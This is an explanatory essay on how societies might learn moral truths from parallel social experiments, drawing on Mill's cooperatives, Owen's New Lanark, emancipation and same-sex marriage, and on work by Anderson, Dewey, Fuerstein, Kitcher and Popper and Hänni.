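# How societies learn about right and wrong from social experiments run in parallel

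## What are experiments in living, and how could a society learn from them?

An experiment in living is an attempt to test the worth of a way of life by living it. The idea comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), who thought that people find out how to live partly as they find out other things, by trying alternatives and looking at the results. Later writers extended it from individuals to workshops, religious communities, towns and states. Each community chooses among options, which are practices, rules or technologies it can adopt or refuse. Others watch, and sometimes most of them settle on the same choice. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone learns what is right in this way. Moral learning is an improvement in moral judgement that comes from responding to reasons or experience. People also change their minds because of fashion, pressure or money, and from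 the outside these changes can look like moral learning.

The workers' cooperatives of the nineteenth century are a clear example. In 1844, working people in Rochdale, a mill town in Lancashire, opened a shop that belonged to its members. It prospered, and people elsewhere heard about it. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, which he published in 1848 and revised for years afterwards, Mill mentions George Holyoake's history of the society and the *Co-operator*, a monthly periodical about the movement. He thought such publicity was causing the rapid growth of similar societies in Lancashire, Yorkshire and London.

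In Paris, after the revolution of 1848, workers set up associations that owned their capital in common and elected their managers. Mill counted more than a hundred that had succeeded. Almost all began by paying every member the same, however much work each did, and almost all later dropped that rule. They kept a fixed minimum, enough to live on, and paid the rest according to work done. Mill describes this as workers correcting their own ideas by experience. He does not say whether the associations copied one another or reached the same conclusion independently.

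### Four steps, and how each can fail

Cases like these run through four steps: variation, observation, comparison and spread, and convergence.

Variation requires communities that are free to depart from the common practice, willing to make sacrifices to do so, and patient enough to continue until the effects show. Law or public opinion can stop them, and so can a sensible preference for letting others go first. Mill expected cooperative societies to adopt improvements once they had proved successful, and thought individuals were more likely to begin something untried. There may also be less variation than the number of communities suggests. Nearly all of a hundred Paris workshops started with equal pay, so on the question of pay they were at first closer to one trial repeated many times than to a hundred different trials.

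To observe an experiment from elsewhere, people need news of its results, including failures. Rochdale was unusually easy to observe because it had its own historian and a movement newspaper. But Mill's survey of cooperative workshops in Paris sets aside the ones that failed, so his readers learn that such workshops can succeed but not how often they do. People can also know that others live differently without treating the differences as evidence. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill remarked that hardly any two countries had settled on the same rules of conduct, yet people in each took their own rules to be self-evident.

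To compare experiments, a society has to work out whether the option being tried caused the result or something else did. Mill admired a Paris house-painter, M. Leclaire, who employed about two hundred men and shared the year's surplus profits with them in proportion to their pay. The scheme seemed to cure the carelessness Leclaire had complained of. But Mill adds in a note that Leclaire admitted fewer than half of his men to the scheme, and used admission to reward deserving workers. He had also attracted an excellent workforce by raising wages before he shared any profits. The good work may therefore have come from the choice of workers rather than from profit-sharing. Failures are as hard to interpret. About twenty of the Paris associations survived the political reaction, police harassment and bad trade of 1854 to 1858. Mill reasonably took their survival as a sign of vitality, but the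 closure of a workshop under police pressure is weak evidence about whether cooperation works.

Even a sound comparison changes nothing elsewhere unless other communities can act on it. Political scientists call the spread of a practice or rule from one community to others diffusion. It requires people who are legally free to copy, who want to, and who copy the part that mattered. English readers could learn of Leclaire's scheme from a magazine in 1845. But according to Mill, English partnership law would have made workmen who shared in profits liable for losses too, so for years nobody in England could safely imitate him. After Parliament changed the law, the owners of some Yorkshire collieries tried a version. Copies can also leave out the part that mattered. Mill reported with regret that a manufacturing society in Rochdale itself had begun to employ hired labourers with no share in the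 profits, which he thought gave up the principle while keeping the name. More generally, *Paradox of diversity*, a paper on cultural evolution, argues that how fast a society innovates depends on its size and interconnectedness, on how accurately people pass information on, and on how many different traits they have to recombine.

Convergence is the end state in which most communities share a practice, whatever the cause. It needs some agreement about what would count as a better result, but it can happen without any learning. Communities may all agree because the same kind of people rule each of them. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that where one class dominates, much of a country's morality grows out of that class's interests and its sense of superiority, as it did between the Spartans and their helots.

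### What a trial can teach

A society may learn three things from an experiment: what an option causes, whether people value those effects once they know them, and whether the option is right. Writers on the subject easily confuse these, and the equal-pay rule in Paris is a good example of how they differ.

The associations presumably learned something about the effect on members' work when extra effort earned nothing extra, though Mill gives no figures for output before and after. The members themselves chose to give up equal pay, which is decent evidence that they valued its replacement more. Mill nevertheless thought equal pay was the more just rule, which the near-unanimous result might seem to rule out. Earlier in the *Principles* he wrote that it "appeals to a higher standard of justice" than paying by work done. He argued that paying by work done is just only so far as people choose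 how much to do, and that where output depends on natural strength or capacity, it gives most to people who already have a natural advantage. He still recommended paying by work done, as a compromise with the selfish characters that existing institutions had formed.

So a hundred workshops could try equal pay and reject it without settling whether it is just. Whether that conclusion is reasonable depends on how much human character can change. If people will always work less hard under equal pay, its failure counts seriously against it, because a rule of justice should be one that people can live by. If a different upbringing would change how they behave, the workshops have tested the rule only on people trained under the old system. Mill thought upbringing could make this difference. His view is respectable, but it can excuse almost any failure, and it can't be tested until somebody actually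 tries the different upbringing.

People may also agree about an experiment's effects but disagree about their worth. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that formal models of group inquiry leave this out, because they treat inquiry as a search for the objectively best approach and assume that scientists with the same evidence agree on the value of each approach they explore. But two neighbouring towns might read the same accounts of a cooperative that is a little poorer and much more equal, and one might want to copy it while the other decides against it. Since neither town has the facts wrong, more data about output will not resolve their disagreement.

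### Mill's case for letting people try

In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill extends his argument for free speech to conduct. He had defended free speech because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, so unity of opinion is worth having only after a full comparison of opposing views. He says the same holds for "modes of action". He argues that because nobody can know beforehand which ways of life are good, there should be different experiments of living, and the worth of different modes of life should be "proved practically" by whoever thinks fit to try them.

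This variety must stop "short of injury to others". Society may compel a person only to prevent harm to someone else, and the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. In principle, the experimenters themselves bear the consequences if an experiment goes badly.

Mill accepts that custom records what earlier people learned. He says it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before, and that the young should be taught the ascertained results of experience. But he treats custom as only presumptive evidence, and gives three reasons not to follow it automatically. First, the people who made the custom may have had too narrow an experience, or have misread it. Second, they may have read it correctly, but the custom may not suit someone whose circumstances or character are unusual. Third, someone who follows a custom merely because it is the custom makes no choice, and so gets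 no practice in judging. This third reason concerns the kind of person conformity produces and would hold even if the custom were perfect, so it does not weaken custom as evidence.

Swan (2007) argues in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry* that people who praise traditional morality rely on too narrow an experience. They know how its rules have served them, which cannot justify certainty about how the rules serve everybody. This is right, but it also applies to innovators. A person who tries something new has only one life's experience of it, in one place, whereas many people have lived under the custom for a long time. A better reply on Mill's behalf is that people who all keep the same custom have nobody to compare themselves with. Even centuries of use will not tell them what they would have gained by doing otherwise, so somebody has to leave the custom before anyone can tell how good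 it was.

Mill wrote that only a few people's experiments are likely to improve on established practice if others adopt them. He thought the rest of society should tolerate the failures because those few people can emerge only in an atmosphere of freedom, and because it will become clear "in time" which uncustomary things deserve to become customs. Good experiments spread by example. The innovator may claim the "freedom to point out the way" but has no right to force anyone to follow it. People who live differently side by side notice from the contrast what is wrong with their own arrangements, and sometimes see how to combine the merits of both.

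Mill thought Europe had worked like this. Its classes and nations were very different from one another and took many different paths. Most wanted to force the others onto their own path, but they mostly failed, and each in time accepted some of what the others had to offer. This is thin as history, because his main evidence is a contrast with China, which he caricatures as having stood still for thousands of years. But he does offer a useful way to tell improvement from fashion. A society can change constantly "provided all change together", as people did with dress. He took this as a sign that nobody was changing for a reason, since the same idea of beauty or convenience would not strike everyone at the same moment.

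Mill's views are in tension over the last of the four steps. He wanted some discoveries to become general customs, but he also thought that people differ too much for one pattern to fit them all. He argued that a man can't get boots that fit unless someone makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is harder to fit than a boot. So for some options, lasting disagreement is the right outcome, and a society that converged on one of them would have misread its results.

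### Putting property on trial

Rules about property seem hard to test without harming others, since one person's property limits what everyone around them can do. Mill's answer in the *Principles* was to keep the trial small. He starts from the premise that a society may distribute its wealth by whatever rules it likes but cannot choose the consequences of those rules, which have to be discovered "by observation and reasoning", like any other truths.

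This led Mill to leave many questions open about communism, by which he meant common ownership with equal division. He called whether people would work less hard under it "an undecided question", and noted that most labourers in England already worked for fixed pay with no stake in the result. He insisted on comparing communism at its best with private property as it might become under better laws, and thought neither had yet had a proper trial. He guessed that the choice would depend mainly on which system left more room for liberty and spontaneity. In the meantime, he thought the various socialist schemes deserved an "opportunity of trial", since people could test them "on a moderate scale" and at no risk to anyone but themselves. Liberty Matters' *Mill and Experimentation* sums up his conditions as voluntary membership, a moderate scale, and the spread of successful arrangements by example.

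In 1932, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote the best-known American version of a similar idea. He argued in a dissent that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic policies without risk to the rest of the country. The term "policy laboratory" comes from this comparison and means a state, province or city whose rules differ from others' and whose results others can observe.

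The conditions that make such a trial acceptable, voluntary membership and a moderate scale, also make it less informative. In *Chapters on Socialism*, left unfinished at his death, Mill allows that quarrels over who does which job would hardly trouble a community of select people who badly wanted the experiment to work. But he adds that a plan for the whole of society has to take account of average people, and of many who fall below the average. A village of volunteers can therefore show that an arrangement is possible without showing that it would work for people who did not volunteer. Mill says less about the problem of scale. A socialist village that buys and sells in a capitalist economy does not show how a country of such villages would run.

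His remedy was to extend the scheme gradually. If the first associations lasted, they would multiply, and "successive portions of the population" would adopt them as they became fit for that life, so each round would test the scheme on a less exceptional group. He contrasted this with the approach of the revolutionaries of his day, who proposed to replace the whole system "at a single stroke" based on an opinion that no trial had confirmed.

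Readers still disagree about where Mill thought the trials would lead. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential John Stuart Mill* (2023) concludes that he favoured an improved and evolving capitalism with freely chosen small experiments alongside it. That fits his remark that private property would prevail for a long time, but it fits less well with his statement, in the chapter on cooperatives, that if mankind kept improving, associations of labourers who owned their capital must be expected to predominate in the end. Either reading is consistent with his method of learning from trials.

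### Owen's managed village

Robert Owen (1771–1858) was already experimenting on a whole community when Mill was a child. Owen, a cotton manufacturer, took over the mills at New Lanark, on the river Clyde in Scotland, from his father-in-law, David Dale. Dale had staffed them partly with about five hundred children from workhouses and charities. The children arrived at six, seven or eight years old, worked from six in the morning to seven at night, and then had lessons.

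Owen says in *A New View of Society* (1813–16) that he changed nearly everything in the village. He stopped taking children from the charities and advised parents to keep their own out of the mills until they were ten. The village school was free for children from five to ten. He sold food, fuel and clothes at low prices, moved the public houses away from the workers' homes, and dealt with theft through checks and persuasion instead of prison. Workers paid one-sixtieth of their wages into a fund for the sick and the old. He says the villagers opposed him for two years before accepting his changes. He reported that theft and drunkenness gave way to industry and sobriety, and that the money he had spent on his workers, whom he called "living machines", was returning more than fifty per cent.

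Many people observed the result. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, puts the number of visitors over about ten years in the thousands. Comparison was the weak step, because Owen had no second village, only the same village under Dale, and he changed schooling, housing, prices, drink and discipline more or less together. The same history holds that the mills succeeded because Owen was a gifted businessman, and that he took their success as proof of his doctrines. Nobody can now separate the effects of his business skill from those of his doctrines. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, notes that Owen also never shared his data or procedures. Owen still announced that proper means could give "any general character" to any community in the world.

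Schliesser is mainly interested in who runs the experiment. In Mill's picture, a person tries out a way of life and judges it. Elizabeth Anderson has read Mill's own life, including the breakdown that followed his strict utilitarian education, as such a test. At New Lanark, the manager, Owen, designed how the villagers lived. Schliesser suggests that one can read *On Liberty* as an attack on the spirit of this early Owenism. Owen's control also affects what we can learn from the trial. He told his fellow manufacturers that their workers were "entirely at your mercy", and his own depended on him for wages, housing, provisions and their children's schooling. When people in that position stop objecting, they may have come to value the new arrangements, or they may have concluded that objecting was useless. New Lanark is therefore fair evidence that the mills could treat workers much better and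 still make money, but much weaker evidence of what the villagers would have chosen.

### Muldoon's collective reading

The philosopher Ryan Muldoon also treats the group as the unit of experiment, but without a manager. In *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living* (2015), he starts from Mill's worry about the pressure to conform and builds on it an account of how a society can justify its political arrangements. He would ground those arrangements in people's ability to reject the consensus and try something else, and he argues against theories of public reason, which ground them in reasons that all citizens share.

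His reading departs from the picture of the lone experimenter in three ways, which Schliesser shows by quotation. First, the experimenters are diverse populations working out how to live with one another. Second, the work never reaches a final verdict, so justification becomes part of "iterated discovery", and perspectives compete permanently. Third, the larger experiments explore ideas of the right as well as ideas of the good. An idea of the good concerns what makes a life go well, and one person can test it, up to a point, by living accordingly. An idea of the right concerns what people owe one another. Nobody can try out a rule of property or religious toleration alone, because the rule exists only where others keep it too, so groups have to run any experiments that bear on the right.

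Muldoon later made this a foundation for social contract theory. His *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* describes a procedure in which people who keep their moral disagreements bargain to revise their society's rules again and again, rather than arguing for one ideal contract. Innovations spread much as they did for Mill. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of the book, small innovations that succeed spread beyond the communities that tried them.

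As Schliesser observes, New Lanark fits part of the description because it was collective, it lasted for years, and Owen treated it as a test of principles that others could apply. It also raises a difficulty for Muldoon. On Schliesser's reading, Muldoon holds that a way of living is justified by how the group succeeds, not by survival alone, so somebody has to decide what counts as success. Owen used profit, sobriety and good order, standards he had brought with him, and his village did well by them. A reader who commented on Schliesser's essay drew the sceptical conclusion that people can use trial and error to choose means once they agree on an end, but not to choose the end itself. Muldoon's permanent competition of perspectives is a partial answer, because no one person sets the test and people with other standards can look at the same village and object. This protects a society against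 settling too early on a bad rule, but it does not yet explain why a rule that survives all the objections would be right, rather than merely acceptable to the people who happened to be judging.

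## Can living under a practice show whether it is right?

Several philosophers who build on Mill think that people who live under a practice gain evidence about its moral worth as well as its effects, but they disagree about what this evidence is.

### Mill's breakdown

Mill's father raised him on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and that pleasures differ in amount but not in kind. In his *Autobiography* (1873), Mill describes how, at twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised that he would not, and fell into a depression that lasted for months. It began to lift when a scene in a French memoir moved him to tears, and Wordsworth's poetry later helped too.

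Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats this episode as an experiment whose result counted against Bentham's view. People use a conception of the good to understand themselves and to decide what to live for, and Mill could no longer use Bentham's for either. As *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* explains, Bentham thought the connection between a pleasure and its object was arbitrary. Mill's teachers had used praise and blame to attach his pleasure to the good of mankind. When he examined the attachment, he stopped feeling it, and Bentham's theory contained no method for getting it back.

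Mill recovered by enjoying things that he thought beautiful or noble. On Anderson's reading, such a pleasure involves recognising that its object is excellent, so nobody can have it while believing that all sources of pleasure are equally good. Mill came to think that pleasures differ in quality. This view could explain both his collapse and his recovery, and he found that he could live by it.

A single case is weak evidence. Overwork or a severe upbringing might have made Mill ill whatever he believed, and he himself thought that anyone could fall into such a state. A follower of Bentham could add that poetry gave Mill more pleasure than politics had. A deeper problem is that a theory can be true and still be bad to live by. If people are happier when they do not aim at happiness, Bentham's theory implies that they should aim at something else. Philosophers call such a theory self-effacing.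 Anderson counts self-effacement as a failure because she expects a conception of the good to guide the people who hold it. That seems right for an account of the good life, which has little other use. It is less convincing for rules about what people owe one another, because a rule can be right even if keeping it makes a person miserable.

### Dewey's hypotheses

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that people could test any value judgement by experience, including judgements about what they owe one another. Fuerstein explains Dewey's view in *Democratic Experiments*. When people run into frustration or conflict in their usual way of doing things, they judge that something else would be better. Dewey treated this judgement as a hypothesis. It predicts that pursuing the new aim will remove the trouble, and that people will still be satisfied once they know what achieving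 it is like, what it requires, and how both affect the other things they care about. People test the judgement by acting on it. If it holds up for many people in varied circumstances, it becomes settled, though new circumstances can reopen it.

Dewey meant more by satisfaction than feeling pleased. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, calls it "deep satisfaction" and lists the conditions Dewey placed on it: careful thought, good information and sympathetic identification with other people. A slaveholder who is content with slavery does not meet them. These conditions make the account far more plausible, but they also build a good deal of morality into the test. A man who sees no reason to sympathise with slaves will not agree that his contentment doesn't count.

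The Paris workers who gave up equal pay fit Dewey's description: they had valued it, saw what it did to other things they cared about, and changed their minds. For Dewey, their hypothesis about what was good had failed, at least for those people at that time. Mill could answer that they had learned only about their own characters, since he still thought equal pay was the more just rule. The disagreement is about whether a rule of justice can be right or wrong apart from whether informed and sympathetic people would be satisfied with it. Dewey thought it could not, and a reader who disagrees will take every result below as weaker evidence than he would.

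### What emancipation tested

During the nineteenth century, the belief that everyone has a right not to be a slave became nearly universal. Most people now regard this change as moral learning. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how anyone can tell that it was learning without assuming that present beliefs are correct. She answers by looking at how the change came about.

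Defenders of slavery based part of their case on the prediction that without force, slaves would work only enough to survive, and the economic growth on which social progress depended would stop. Emancipation tested this prediction. As Fuerstein summarises Anderson's findings, economic incentives were enough to make people productive, and as countries industrialised, their prosperity depended much less on the kind of farm labour that slaves had done.

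This result was about output, and slavery would have been wrong even if it had been the most productive system. The prediction mattered morally because it rested on the belief that black people were lazy by nature and wanted nothing beyond subsistence. If they worked when they had something to gain, then slavery had caused their apparent idleness. So the experiment removed one of the main excuses for treating them as less than other workers. But anyone who accepted slavery without that excuse could not have learned from the experiment that it was wrong.

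People could also disagree about what the results meant. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all tried systems of free labour after slavery ended. In Jamaica, many freed people left the sugar estates to farm their own land, and sugar production fell. A planter could take this as proof that the old prediction had been right. The freed people could reply that they were working hard for themselves, and that they would not really be free if they had to keep cutting cane for their former owners on the same owners' terms. Anderson argues that such struggles shaped how people understood freedom and partly corrected racist views of black workers. She concludes that in all three countries they led to more freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted on the basis of their own moral arguments.

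She draws a general rule from this: an experiment is more likely to correct moral bias when everyone it affects can help design and interpret it. New Lanark did not meet this condition, because Owen chose both the changes and the standards by which he judged them. Emancipation only partly met it. Freed people had to fight for a say, and in the American South white governments later took much of it away. The terms of labour therefore reflected who had power as well as who had the better argument, and a historian has to separate these influences before drawing a moral lesson from the outcome.

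### Practice before agreement

A person could accept that the predictions about free labour were false and still not care what happened to the workers. Fuerstein thinks new practices can change this indifference too. He starts by observing that major reforms in American history often came before most people approved of them. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, and officials carried out the ruling against massive opposition, which faded only over many years. If people learned about justice mainly by exchanging reasons, we would expect agreement to come before reform.

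Fuerstein argues that people judge moral questions partly through emotions, which depend on how they picture the people involved. They get these pictures from ordinary life, at work, at school and among their neighbours, and existing rules decide whom they meet there and on what terms. The rules can therefore shape the emotions people use to judge them. For example, opponents of redistribution often think of the poor as lazy, but they may think so because rich and poor live apart, which is partly an effect of the tax system under debate. More discussion or imagination will not help much, because people bring the same pictures to both. Fuerstein concludes that somebody has to change the practice first, so that people can form relationships in which they see one another more accurately and with more sympathy.

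Discussion is still important in his account. A group with a grievance works out a remedy through discussion and persuades enough people to try it somewhere, perhaps in one workplace or classroom. As the group gains power, it tries the remedy on a larger scale. After further discussion, people decide whether to make the change a settled norm, adjust it or abandon it.

Fuerstein's main example is same-sex marriage. In the years before 2015, gay couples increasingly married and raised children openly, and the dire consequences opponents had predicted did not appear. So far this resembles Anderson's account of free labour. Fuerstein adds that heterosexual people got to know these couples as couples, among friends and at school events, which had been impossible while they had to hide. Opinion softened, which made it easier to pass new laws, and the new laws made such families more common and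 more visible.

The order of events only partly supports Fuerstein's claim. The Week's *The democratic triumph of gay marriage* cites a Gallup poll, published the month before the Supreme Court's national ruling of June 2015, in which 60 per cent of Americans already supported same-sex marriage. Nationally, then, majority support came before the final legal step. His claim fits better in the states that legalized same-sex marriage early, when most Americans still opposed it. Some judges also changed their minds before any state had tried the practice. The legal scholar Eskridge recounts that judges in the 1970s saw no similarity between bans on same-sex marriage and the bans on interracial marriage that the Supreme Court had struck down in 1967. In 1993, Hawaii's Supreme Court accepted the comparison. Its judges had never lived under legal same-sex marriage, although they could have known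 gay couples.

A writer in The Argument, an online magazine, offers a rival explanation, giving much of the credit to activists who stopped debating whether homosexuality was wrong and talked about "marriage equality" instead. Most Americans already agreed that the government should treat people equally, so the activists were asking them to apply a principle they held. This is persuasion by reasons, which Fuerstein thinks is not enough by itself. Both explanations could be true. To tell how much each contributed, one would want to know whether opinion among people who had heard the same arguments moved faster where couples could marry sooner.

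Desegregation fits the claim about timing better, but the cause of the change in attitudes is harder to identify. The Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act followed within about a decade of the first integrated schools, so the effects of contact are hard to separate from those of new legal and political power. Fuerstein cites psychological research in which people with friends in another group feel less anxiety and prejudice towards it, and other research that links integrated schools to lower implicit bias. This is decent support, though less prejudiced people are presumably also quicker to make such friends. He describes American integration as still radically incomplete.

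### What a moral experiment is worth

If experience can teach people about morality, they may have reason to make sacrifices for it, even to risk acting wrongly. In the draft paper *Moral Experiments*, Popper and Hänni (2023) try to work out how much they should sacrifice. Their experiments test a moral belief and not only a factual one. Suppose a friend, Alice, asks how she looks in an unflattering new dress. You would usually lie, but this time you tell the truth. She reacts exactly as you predicted: she is a little hurt, thanks you and changes clothes. You have learned nothing new about Alice, but you may find that you no longer think telling her the truth was wrong.

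Popper and Hänni argue that imagining a scene does not teach people the same thing as living through it, because they put less effort into imaginary choices, which they can stop thinking about and which make nobody suffer. They cite an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), whose subjects could shock one mouse to spare five others. People who believed the mice were real were more likely to give the shock than people who only imagined the choice. The experiment does not show which choices are better. Popper and Hänni say they know of no experiment on whether facing a real dilemma changes how people handle the next one.

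For the value of moral information they use a formula from earlier work on moral uncertainty:

v(a) = Σ P(theory i) · vᵢ(a given theory i)

The value of an action is the average of how good it would be under each moral theory that might be correct, weighted by the probability that the theory is correct.

One example is a class in which students butcher and cook a chicken. A person thinks two theories are equally likely, one on which animals count morally and one on which only humans do. A vegan life is worth 1,000,000 units under either theory. A meat-eating life is worth nothing if animals count and 2,000,000 units if only humans do. (The draft's first version of the example assigns these payoffs to the wrong theories.) The person can flip a coin to decide how to eat for life, or give up 100 units to take the class, which is assumed to reveal the correct theory.

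| | If animals count | If only humans count | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Take the class | 999,900 | 1,999,900 | 1,499,900 |
| Gain from the class | 499,900 | 499,900 | 499,900 |

The class is worth taking whichever theory is correct, because a student who takes it ends up with the vegan life only if animals count. The phrase "given theory i" in the formula accounts for this. Without it, the class would look like an even gamble between a vegan and a meat-eating life, minus 100 units, because the person does not know what the class will reveal. The class would then wrongly come out worse than the coin under both theories.

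Information is also worth more when it comes early. In a second version of the example, the person lives for 10,000 days, chooses each day's meals by flipping a coin, and can take the class on day T. The class improves each later day by 50 units on average, because the coin is already right half the time, so it is worth up to 50 × (10,000 − T). (The draft uses 100 instead of 50, which would be correct only if the coin were always wrong.) Young people and new fields have the most decisions ahead, so they have the most to gain from experiments.

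The example is easier than most real cases in two ways. First, the class is worthwhile under each theory separately, so nobody has to compare units of value between theories. If killing the chicken were itself a wrong of 600,000 units under the theory that animals count, the class would be a mistake under that theory but worthwhile under the other, and the answer would depend on a common scale that neither theory provides. Second, the example assumes that the student knows in advance which results are possible and what each would mean. Popper and Hänni admit that someone who understood all this could often reach the conclusion by thought alone. They also think the formula leaves out an important kind of lesson, such as when someone who had considered only justice notices that mercy matters too.

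### When the experiment changes the judge

All of these accounts rely on the judgment of people who have lived through the experiment, and the experiment may have changed them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have known otherwise and also changes what she cares about. Having a first child is a standard example. A woman cannot properly imagine it beforehand, and afterwards she judges it by preferences it gave her. Even if she is glad, it is unclear why her later preferences should count for more than her earlier ones. Philosophers also worry about adaptive preferences, which form when people come to want only what they can get.

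Fuerstein himself raises the problem that, if new practices reshape people's feelings, a movement for even worse racial segregation could have succeeded in the same way. White Americans would have had even less contact with black Americans, thought even worse of them, and come to see the new arrangement as just.

Suppose, in the butchery example, that killing a chicken disgusts nine students in ten so much that they give up meat, whichever theory is correct. If animals count, the class is then worth 399,900 units more than the coin. If only humans count, it is worth 400,100 less. At even odds, the student can expect to lose 100 units, which is the fee. The class changes most of its students sincerely and for life, but their change of heart is not evidence for either theory, because they would have reacted the same way if the other had been true.

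So anyone who relies on changed feelings needs some reason to think that those feelings would have been different if the practice had been wrong. Fuerstein offers two reasons. One is that integration gives people more accurate beliefs about one another, while segregation cuts off the contact that would correct false ones. This is a good reply because one can often check whether a belief about a group is accurate without first deciding how the group ought to be treated. But knowing people better does not settle how much their interests should count, and some people dislike their neighbours more the better they know them.

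Fuerstein's other reason is that in a democracy the people harmed by a practice also help judge it. They have reason to object, and they can use their rights to speak, organise and vote to recruit others. He therefore expects unjust changes to be unstable, though he offers no guarantee and thinks the process often takes generations. American segregation lasted for generations despite regular elections. Fuerstein could fairly reply that most black Southerners could not vote in them, but that reply limits his argument to experiments in which the people at risk already have real power.

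It also requires them to see that they have been wronged. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) discusses what the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls false consciousness. A community reserves some ways of life for one group, and some members of another group who could also flourish in them accept that such lives are not for people like them. Kitcher's main example is women under patriarchy. If no woman complains, sympathetic men may reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong. Kitcher therefore wants societies to review such restrictions from time to time, even if nobody has challenged them. Such reviews would help, but they would hardly help animals, which cannot take part in them and whose treatment is the subject of the butchery class.

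To decide which of two pleasures is better, Mill relied on the preference of people who have experienced both, and Gibbs (1986) notes that Plato had argued along similar lines. This rule excludes people who have adapted to the only life they know. It does not deal with Paul's worry, because someone who has lived both ways has usually lived one after the other and may favour whichever came last. Their judgment would be more convincing if people who moved from a segregated community to an integrated one and people who moved the other way preferred the same one. Few historical cases allow such a comparison.

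### Errors that every trial shares

Careful judges may all be wrong in the same way. Popper and Hänni treat moral intuitions as data, and they accept that ten experiments with the same flaw should be less persuasive than ten with different flaws. If n equally reliable trials have errors with correlation r, they provide only as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent trials. With a correlation of one half, ten trials provide as much evidence as about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of trials provides more than two would.

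People lived with slavery, for example, for thousands of years in many societies, and for most of that time few of the free members thought it was wrong. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, an essay on one of Anderson's lectures, describes John Newton, who captained slave ships before he became a priest and wrote "Amazing Grace". He was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the trade while he was in it. He looked back on it with horror only later, after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Anderson's explanation is that powerful people easily mistake their own interest for what is right. Slaveholders would have kept making that mistake with another century of experience.

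Popper and Hänni reply that experiments should be given less weight where there is a specific reason to expect bias. They suspect that evolution has given people strong intuitions in favour of family and of those close to them in space and time, so experiments on duties to strangers may mislead. Results from experiments about the far future would come too late to be useful. In such areas they would give more weight to general moral reasoning, which they never meant experiments to replace. This is sensible, but it works only for biases that somebody has already identified, and Newton would not have recognised his own income as a reason to distrust his conscience.

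Anderson's rule that everyone affected should help to interpret an experiment is a better remedy, because it works even if no one knows in advance where the error is. Slaves and slaveholders may both have been biased, but in different directions, so a few witnesses with different interests can add more than many more witnesses like those already heard.

### From results to "ought"

The oldest objection is that an experiment can show only what happened, and nothing about what ought to happen follows from that alone. This is logically correct. Dewey replies by defining value so that results bear on it directly. On his definition, to call something good is to predict that informed and sympathetic people will be satisfied with it. But he then needs an argument that their satisfaction is what matters, and he could not get that argument from an experiment.

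Fuerstein makes a similar objection to the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who defines moral progress as change that comes from learning from experience and solving problems, without reference to any fixed goal. He observes that supporters of Donald Trump also claim to have learned from experience. In their view, mass immigration was a failed experiment that showed the need for tighter restrictions. Fuerstein thinks they are badly wrong, but says that to explain why, he would have to appeal to facts and moral claims about immigration itself, and not only to how they formed their opinion. He concludes that calling a change "learning" always presupposes some standard of what is right, and that Dewey's own standard is openly liberal.

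Kitcher tries to do without such a standard. In his ideal conversation, everyone a decision might affect takes part, has the best available information, and treats the others as equals and with sympathy. A change counts as progress if people would keep it through all further conversations of this kind. He works out what the ideal conversation looks like by studying cases he is already confident were progress, such as the abolition of slavery. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* considers the objection that history only describes, and replies on Kitcher's behalf that scholars also study scientific method by looking at how successful sciences gained knowledge. The comparison is reasonable, but choosing which cases were successful is itself a moral judgement, so someone who doubts that abolition was progress has no reason to trust a method drawn from it.

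The more modest reply is that experiments can support moral conclusions when combined with other assumptions, just as a scientific result supports a theory only together with assumptions that the experiment did not test. For a moral conclusion, one of these assumptions has to be moral, for instance that a law is unjust if it harms people for no good reason. If both sides accept this, they can settle their dispute by finding out whether the law harms anyone and whether the reasons given for it are true. Many of slavery's defenders gave reasons that depended on facts, and to that extent the results of emancipation could test their position.

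Some opponents of same-sex marriage predicted that it would harm children, and the lives of actual families could count against that prediction. Others thought such marriages wrong in themselves, which gave them no prediction that a happy couple next door could disprove. Some of them may still have changed their minds after years as neighbours. On Fuerstein's account, they learned something if they had come to see the couple more accurately, but not if they had only got used to them.

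## When communities come to share a practice, have they learned?

When most countries come to share a law, it is even harder to tell who learned what, or whether anyone learned anything, than when a single neighbour adopts it. At least six causes can produce this convergence, and each should leave a different pattern in the historical record.

| Cause | How the practice spreads | What to look for in the record |
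|---|---|---|
| Learning from results | Communities adopt a practice after seeing what it did elsewhere | Adoption comes after the results, speeds up after successes and stops or reverses after failures |
| Imitation of the prestigious | Communities copy those they admire | Adoption follows rank, often before any results, and people copy dress and titles along with laws |
| Conquest or legal force | A stronger power imposes the practice | Adoption dates match invasions, treaties or court orders, and the practice may lapse when the power withdraws |
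| Competition | Communities with the practice grow and replace others | The practice becomes more common although few communities change their minds |
| Migration | People move to communities that have the practice | Populations shift first, and the communities they left may change their rules later |
| Common circumstances | Similar conditions push communities the same way | Communities with little contact adopt the practice when they reach the same conditions, such as a level of wealth |

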